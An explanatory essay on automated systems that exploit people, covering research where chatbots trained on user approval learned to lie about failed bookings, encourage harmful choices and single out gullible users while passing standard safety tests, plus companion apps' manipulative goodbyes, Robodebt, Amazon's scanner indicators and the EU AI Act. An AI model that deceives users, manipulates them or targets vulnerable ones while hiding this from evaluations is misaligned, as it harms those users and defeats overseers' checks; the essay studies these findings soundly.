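In one setting, a user talked about a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and approved of replies that supported giving in. The models were almost harmless at first but soon encouraged the user. In another, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. A third setting involved people who were undecided about something harmful, such as whether to try smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good time and rated later replies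 more highly, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers concede that this last setting is unrealistic.

The most worrying result came when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to harmfully encourage these users while giving everyone else proper advice. Its response switched from proper advice to harmful encouragement when the researchers changed only these traits in a person's description.

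Ordinary checks could easily miss that a model had learned to target the 2% of users who were susceptible. Someone who read 20 random conversations would have about a 67% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model scored the same as it had before training. Reading a model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before replying, the text nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

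The researchers established that a model trained on approval can find a vulnerable minority of users if there is one. Their study can't be used to estimate how many real people reward harmful replies, because they wrote the simulated users to do so. They also tested only models with up to 27 billion parameters, which were small even then.

Ruth could belong to both groups in the same week. A system trained on her ratings might learn to tell from her messages whether she was in her Tuesday or her Friday mood, and to support that mood. Its skill at detecting her ambivalence would then make it less helpful to her. Nobody has tested this case, but the training method that Williams and colleagues used rewards this kind of distinction.

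### Companion apps and goodbyes

*AI companions* are chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or confidants. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so longer use tends to bring in more revenue. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations, people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A goodbye makes clear that the person means to leave, so an app can use it to decide when to try to stop them.

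The researchers tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, although the researchers call these conversations "real farewells" in the paper's summary. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers judged whether the app's answer was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
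| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included hinting at something the user would miss, claiming that the chatbot would suffer, and describing it physically holding the user back.

To find out whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues built their own chatbot and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes. They then told participants to send a goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral message or one of five manipulative messages modelled on those from the apps, and participants could leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange in an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop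 using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Further messages | Likely to drop the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

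The paper's headline figure, that these tactics raise engagement "up to 14×", applies only to the number of messages, which was close to zero after a neutral reply. The most effective tactic made people stay about six times as long, or an extra 82 seconds. A repeat with 1,160 people, using only that tactic, found the same effect after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so the effect doesn't depend on a long acquaintance. People who received the teasing message were more curious than the others, but they didn't find the prospect of continuing more enjoyable.

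Staying after a goodbye can show ambivalence. If Ruth tells a companion chatbot at midnight that she is going to bed, and it answers that it has something to tell her, she may want both to sleep and to hear it. Everyone whose conversation the researchers examined in that condition showed this curiosity. But across all five manipulative conditions, 75% of the people who sent another message said again that they were leaving, and many were only being polite. One assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". These people had not changed their minds, and a company that counted their messages as engagement would misread them.

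The design may also make the effect look more like manipulation than it is. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and some may have been happy to keep talking. The neutral reply needed no answer, whereas most of the manipulative ones invited one. Comparing the manipulative replies with a harmless question, such as "Goodbye! Did you have a nice time?", would show how much of the effect comes from ordinary courtesy.

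The last column of the table matters for what companies are likely to do. Clinging and coercive messages made people want to leave the app, so a company has a commercial reason to remove those messages. The teasing message kept people longest, with no loss to the imaginary company. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own data suggest something slightly different. Participants rated the teasing message as more manipulative than the neutral one but were no more inclined to quit.

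### Observed behaviour and inferred intent

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms "actively exploit" goodbyes, and they treat Flourish as evidence that a company's aims shape its app. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), and it sold no premium extras at the time. But it is only one app, and it differs from the others in many ways. The researchers also saw only the apps' replies, not the instructions or training behind them.

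A chatbot might send clinging replies to people who try to leave because the company told it to delay them. Such replies could also emerge without anyone asking for them if the company trained the chatbot on session length. Or the chatbot may be imitating fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay. Imitation is a plausible explanation for Character.ai, which advertises characters created by its users. The researchers picked popular characters at random, so some may have been possessive by design. Longer sessions are profitable, which explains why a company might leave such replies in place, but not how they arose.

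Outsiders could narrow down the cause of the clinging replies by giving the same characters to the underlying model without the company's instructions, or by comparing versions from before and after training on engagement. If the replies appeared only after that training, it would be the likely cause. Proving that somebody wanted them would require the company's own records.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that feeds often cause harm without anyone intending it. The feeds work as designed, but quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns mainly from those reactions. Each prediction then changes what people see and do next, and that behaviour becomes new training data. This fits the results from Twitter and X. However, it is a position paper without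 new data, and it explains so many social problems by the same mechanism that it would be hard to refute as a whole. It also explains only how a harmful pattern starts. Once a company knows about such a pattern, it chooses whether to keep it, and OpenAI chose to remove one.

### Remedies

An alternative to ranking posts by engagement is to rank them by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing, from the roughly 20 posts each participant had rated, the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the one ranked by engagement. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and fewer posts came from political opponents. People's considered wishes can therefore be partisan too, which is a problem for any remedy that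 relies on reflection to remove bias.

When participants had rated several posts equally, the researchers favoured the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This sharply reduced hostility to opponents in the selected posts without increasing the number from the reader's own side. The researchers had only about 20 posts to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions might get better or worse results.

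*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) offers people more direct control over their feeds. Participants set the values they wanted in their feeds, and a program re-ranked the posts to match. The new order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking, which confirms that the two methods produce different feeds but not that people are better off with the new one. Epstein, whose team has built a similar browser extension, warned in Stanford's summary that such feeds could become echoes of a person's own tastes.

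*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults clearly distinguished the news that draws engagement from the news that an ideal feed would put first. They judged a feed as a whole, for example by its balance of viewpoints, and weighed trustworthiness against relevance. Users can't express such judgements with a "not interested" button under each post, because someone might enjoy any one video about a celebrity quarrel and still not want a feed made up of them.

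Another approach is to rank posts without knowing what each person wants. Northwestern (2026), an American university, reports a two-month field test of three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order, and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and people who post constantly, and more to constructive discussion. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment. If the result holds on large commercial platforms, it would weaken the argument that a calmer feed must be less enjoyable. However, this approach leaves designers to decide what counts as toxic or constructive.

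OpenAI promised to test its chatbots for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if users like it in trials. The second promise is more important, because the 2025 trial had favoured a model that behaved badly. The company also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should discourage flattery that people regret the next day. But a system that aims at long-term satisfaction can also increase it by changing what satisfies a person, as the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories showed.

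Correcting a model during training is difficult. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. The models gave harmful encouragement nearly as often as before but did better on the standard safety tests, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips. It asked one user whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user would discover a false booking by the time they reached the airport, but might never find out why the chatbot had advised against the trip.

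## Official cases and legal limits

Official investigators can demand internal records and question staff, which outside researchers usually can't. In Australia's inquiry into the Robodebt welfare debt scheme, the government produced more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses gave evidence, according to the preface to the findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In France, the data protection regulator inspected Amazon's offices and two of its warehouses before fining the company over its monitoring of workers.

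Both systems treated people as more regular than they are, though neither used machine learning. Robodebt applied a fixed formula to tax records, and the disputed Amazon indicators applied fixed time limits to data from handheld scanners.

### How income averaging created debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and higher earnings in a fortnight mean a lower payment. Robodebt, which the Department of Human Services began running in 2015, used the tax office's annual figures to look for people who had reported too little. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry set up in 2022, records that the department relied heavily on *income averaging*, which spreads a year's income evenly over the year. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the data for the Commission, explains in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt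 debts* that the department based debts on the difference between this averaged income and what people had reported.

Suppose Mia works from July to December and is unemployed from January to June. The Australian financial year starts in July and contains 26 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
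|---|---|---|
| What Mia earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What she reported | Nothing, as she wasn't claiming | A$0 |
| The benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Her income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| The benefit due on the averaged income | Not claimed | A$50 |

Mia was entitled to every dollar she received. With an averaged income of A$1,000, though, each payment would have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50. The formula therefore gives an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and a total debt of A$5,850, although her reports were true.

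This error doesn't cancel out over the year. Averaging moves half of Mia's wages into the months when she was claiming, and in the other months she received no benefit that could be corrected in her favour. Averaging can therefore create a debt, but never a refund, for anyone who claims only while out of work.

Robodebt's income-averaging formula would be accurate for somebody who earned the same amount every fortnight. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, Whiteford points out that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

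Mia's record is an example of context-dependence. Her reports conflict with her annual income only if an official ignores when she earned the money. The formula created the apparent inconsistency, which the department then treated as a sign that she had been overpaid. She could contest the debt with payslips, but the scheme covered years going back to 2010–11, and many people no longer had their payslips.

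### The Royal Commission's findings

The Commission reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. The prime minister's statement (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*) quotes the Commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave some of the evidence.

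The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is an average of roughly A$4,000 per person.

Officials had many chances to discover the mistake. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, though he thought at the time that the department "can't possibly have done that". *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. It continued until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running. Those decisions helped the people who appealed, but the department kept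 using the formula for everyone else.

The scheme may have lasted partly because of its origin. The minister had proposed it as a budget measure, so the money recovered was an obvious proxy for its success, and false debts that people paid added to that total just as real ones did.

### Compensation to date

A first settlement, in 2021, provided A$112 million but didn't account for what the Commission later uncovered. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a second settlement. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). This brings compensation under the two settlements to A$587 million. The scheme's total cost to the government is much higher, at more than A$2.4 billion according to SBS News, largely because the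 government also had to refund or cancel the debts.

The payments were due before the end of 2026, and the government planned to exempt them from tax and from the income tests for other benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Without that exemption, compensation for a wrong assessment could have reduced a recipient's other benefits. OPAX, a site that tracks parliament, lists the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) as passed by 18 September. The company that funded the class action has appealed over its own share, so the litigation isn't over yet (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

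### Amazon's warehouse scanners

Amazon France Logistique runs Amazon's large warehouses in France. Workers there carry scanners that record each item they shelve, pick or pack, and the company uses the records to calculate measures of each person's quality, productivity and inactivity. In December 2023 the French data protection regulator, CNIL, fined the company €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three indicators that it considered illegal:

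- "Stow Machine Gun" signalled an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" signalled that a scanner had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signalled interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

CNIL accepted that Amazon needed to monitor its operations closely, but pointed out that the company already had many other real-time measures for quality and safety. It objected that workers might have to justify every interruption, however short, and considered that the monitoring kept them under continuous pressure.

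The indicators show when a scanner stopped but not why. A 12-minute gap looks the same whether the worker was chatting, helping a colleague or feeling ill. A supervisor could find out by asking, so the harm depends partly on whether the company checks the reason for a gap before judging the worker.

CNIL also objected to the company keeping all this data for 31 days. It argued that supervisors could use live data to see who needed help, and that weekly totals would be enough for appraisals and training.

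Amazon disagreed with the fine. A spokesperson called such systems "industry standard" and said they were necessary for safety, quality, efficiency and on-time delivery (Insurance Journal, *French Regulator Fines Amazon for ‘Intrusive’ Staff Surveillance*, 2024). The company appealed in March 2024, calling CNIL's conclusions "factually incorrect" (ThePrint, *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*).

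On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, upheld the appeal in part, ruling that all three indicators were lawful and cutting the fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* quotes the court's reasons. The speed indicator covered only one kind of task and served to find possible storage errors, so it didn't force anyone to work at a particular pace. The idle-time indicator ignored short pauses. The court understood the latency indicator to cover only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks, a narrower reading than CNIL's summary suggests.

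The judges agreed with CNIL about the 31 days, because Amazon hadn't shown why it needed to keep each indicator for so long. They called this breach serious negligence. *Veille juridique* (2026), a legal digest from the French trade union Force Ouvrière, also lists two findings that Amazon had not contested: it failed to inform temporary workers properly and to secure the video surveillance software. The case is therefore poor support for the claim that timing workers' pauses is illegal in France, although the original decision is still often cited as support for it.

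The two cases also support opposite conclusions about how much detail an institution should hold, because detailed records can help a person but can also be used to put her under pressure. More detail would have protected Mia, because her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight. In the warehouse case, CNIL wanted the company to rely on weekly totals, because a manager can judge whether someone has mastered a task without seeing a month of timed pauses.

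### An airline's chatbot

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's customer-service chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answer and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

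The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish whether the chatbot used machine learning. The tribunal didn't need to know, because a company is responsible for what it tells customers on its website, whatever means it uses.

### Three bans in the EU AI Act

CNIL fined Amazon under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which applies to both fixed rules and machine learning. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies only to AI systems, and three of its bans concern how these systems treat people.

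| Banned practice | What it involves | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and so lead to a choice they would not otherwise have made | The result must be significant harm, or be reasonably likely to be |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Materially distorting someone's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability or specific social or economic situation | The same |
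| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |

The first two bans can apply even if nobody intended the system to distort behaviour, as long as it has that effect. The Act's preamble states that ordinary, lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation and that lawful psychological treatment isn't banned. It justifies the third ban partly by the weak scientific basis for reading emotions, much as Barrett and colleagues had argued.

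In its February 2025 guidelines on the bans, the European Commission explains that a system can count as manipulative if it learned manipulative techniques in training, for instance by gaming human feedback. That would cover the kind of model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval.

The Commission reads the emotion ban as covering job applicants as well as employees, but only where a system uses *biometric data*, such as a face or a voice. A call centre may not track its employees' anger from their voices, but this ban doesn't stop it from tracking customers' anger that way. The ban doesn't cover analysing the emotion in a written message, or detecting tiredness or pain, which the Act treats as physical states. The medical and safety exception is narrow and doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work.

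All three bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and since that August companies have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean. In 2026, EU lawmakers worked on a proposal to simplify and adjust some of the Act's other rules, and a newsletter from the law firm DWF (2026) reports the position that member states' governments took on it. The Commission's draft mainly delayed obligations for systems classed as high-risk and did not change these three bans.

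### Applying the bans to the cases

The AI Act would not have stopped Robodebt even if Australia had been in the EU. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. If a trained model had produced the debts, lawyers could argue over whether the Act's ban on manipulation applied. A false demand can lead people to pay money they would otherwise have kept, and the harm was significant. But a regulator would have to show that the system used a deceptive technique and didn't just miscalculate. The GDPR would be more useful because it gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated important decisions, whatever technology makes them.

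Amazon's indicators are fixed rules too, and they measure activity without inferring emotion. If the company added cameras to detect which workers were frustrated, the emotion ban would apply. A trained model that ranked workers by productivity would normally count as high-risk, which is legal but carries extra duties.

The airline's chatbot gave a customer, Moffatt, a wrong answer, apparently by mistake, and the error cost Moffatt a few hundred dollars. These facts don't suggest purposeful deception or significant harm. Moffatt won under the ordinary law of negligence.

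The emotion ban wouldn't apply if Ruth's quit-smoking app read hesitation from her face while she was at home. It probably would if her employer used the app to monitor staff, because the Commission interprets "emotion" broadly. In either setting the app could analyse what she typed, because the ban restricts the use of faces and voices but not written words, although words were generally the best evidence of ambivalence in the video studies.

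The list of vulnerabilities also has a gap. It covers age, disability and social or economic situation, but not Ruth's wavering at half past five on Fridays. An app that learned to sell to her at that moment would have to fall under the manipulation ban instead, and a regulator would need to show that she had made a choice she "would not have otherwise taken". That comparison is fairly clear for someone with settled wants, but Ruth might have bought the packet anyway, and she would have given different answers on Tuesday and on Friday. The law's test may therefore be hardest to apply to the people whose conflicts a system can most easily exploit.

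Many of the techniques products use to keep people's attention also don't cause significant harm, such as a companion app's attempt to delay a goodbye by a minute or two. These small losses can add up across millions of users. The Commission accepts that harm can build up over time, but a regulator would still have to connect the total to a particular technique.

### The case for standardised treatment

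Treating everyone individually, as these cases might suggest institutions should, depends on somebody's judgement, which can vary with tiredness, as radiologists' diagnoses do, or with prejudice. An official with wide discretion may be kinder to a claimant who is articulate or who resembles the official. A rule that pays everyone with the same income the same amount leaves less room for such favouritism, provided the rule itself isn't discriminatory.

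Rules are also fast, which matters to someone who needs her first payment this week. They are predictable too, so Mia can work out what she should receive and notice if the department gets it wrong. She would find it much harder to challenge an official's impression that she seemed evasive.

Treating everyone the same way can even suit ambivalent people better than trying to detect their ambivalence. Suppose a clinic could either offer nicotine patches to every smoker or use a program to pick out those who seem ready to quit. The video studies showed that such programs can wrongly flag many people as ambivalent, so a clinic that used one might deny patches to many smokers who were ready for them. Offering patches to everyone avoids this error, and Ruth can accept the offer on a Tuesday without first convincing anyone that she wants to quit.

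Robodebt is a weak argument against fixed rules, because a rule that used Mia's actual earnings in each fortnight would have given the right answer, and the law already required it. The department substituted a cheaper calculation that was correct only for people with steady incomes. A caseworker who made the same mistake would have harmed the people on one caseload, but the automated system applied it to hundreds of thousands. Repeating an error at this scale is the main danger of standardisation. Standardisation also has a benefit, because people wronged in the same way could prove it together in a class action, whereas four hundred thousand separate errors of judgement would have been far harder to identify and put right.

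The defence fails when people can't get a bad rule changed. Claimants won at tribunals for years while the formula stayed in use, so the scheme operated at the scale of a standardised system without the correction that should accompany it. A sensible compromise is to apply a rule by default and let a person show it doesn't fit her, without making her prove her innocence from old payslips. That costs money, and it helps confident people more than others, which brings back some of the unfairness the rule was meant to remove.

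### How common such failures are

Official inquiries are the best evidence of what happened in a particular case, but they provide almost no evidence of how often similar things happen, because investigators don't choose cases at random and seldom examine systems that work well. CNIL opened its investigation after press reports and also received complaints from employees, and Australia set up a Royal Commission after years of public criticism.

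Known scandals don't show what share of automated systems fail, because ten scandals could come from 20 systems (a 50% failure rate) or from 20,000 (0.05%). They also don't give a reliable minimum for the harm, because people who don't realise a formula has harmed them never complain. Some people who received Robodebt notices paid without knowing the debt was false.

To estimate the error rate, auditors would need a full register of the automated systems that institutions use. They could then choose systems at random and recalculate a random sample of each one's decisions from original records such as payslips. They would also have to check comparable decisions made by officials without such systems. A 3% error rate would be a reason to abandon automation if officials got 1% of decisions wrong, but a reason to extend it if they got 10% wrong.
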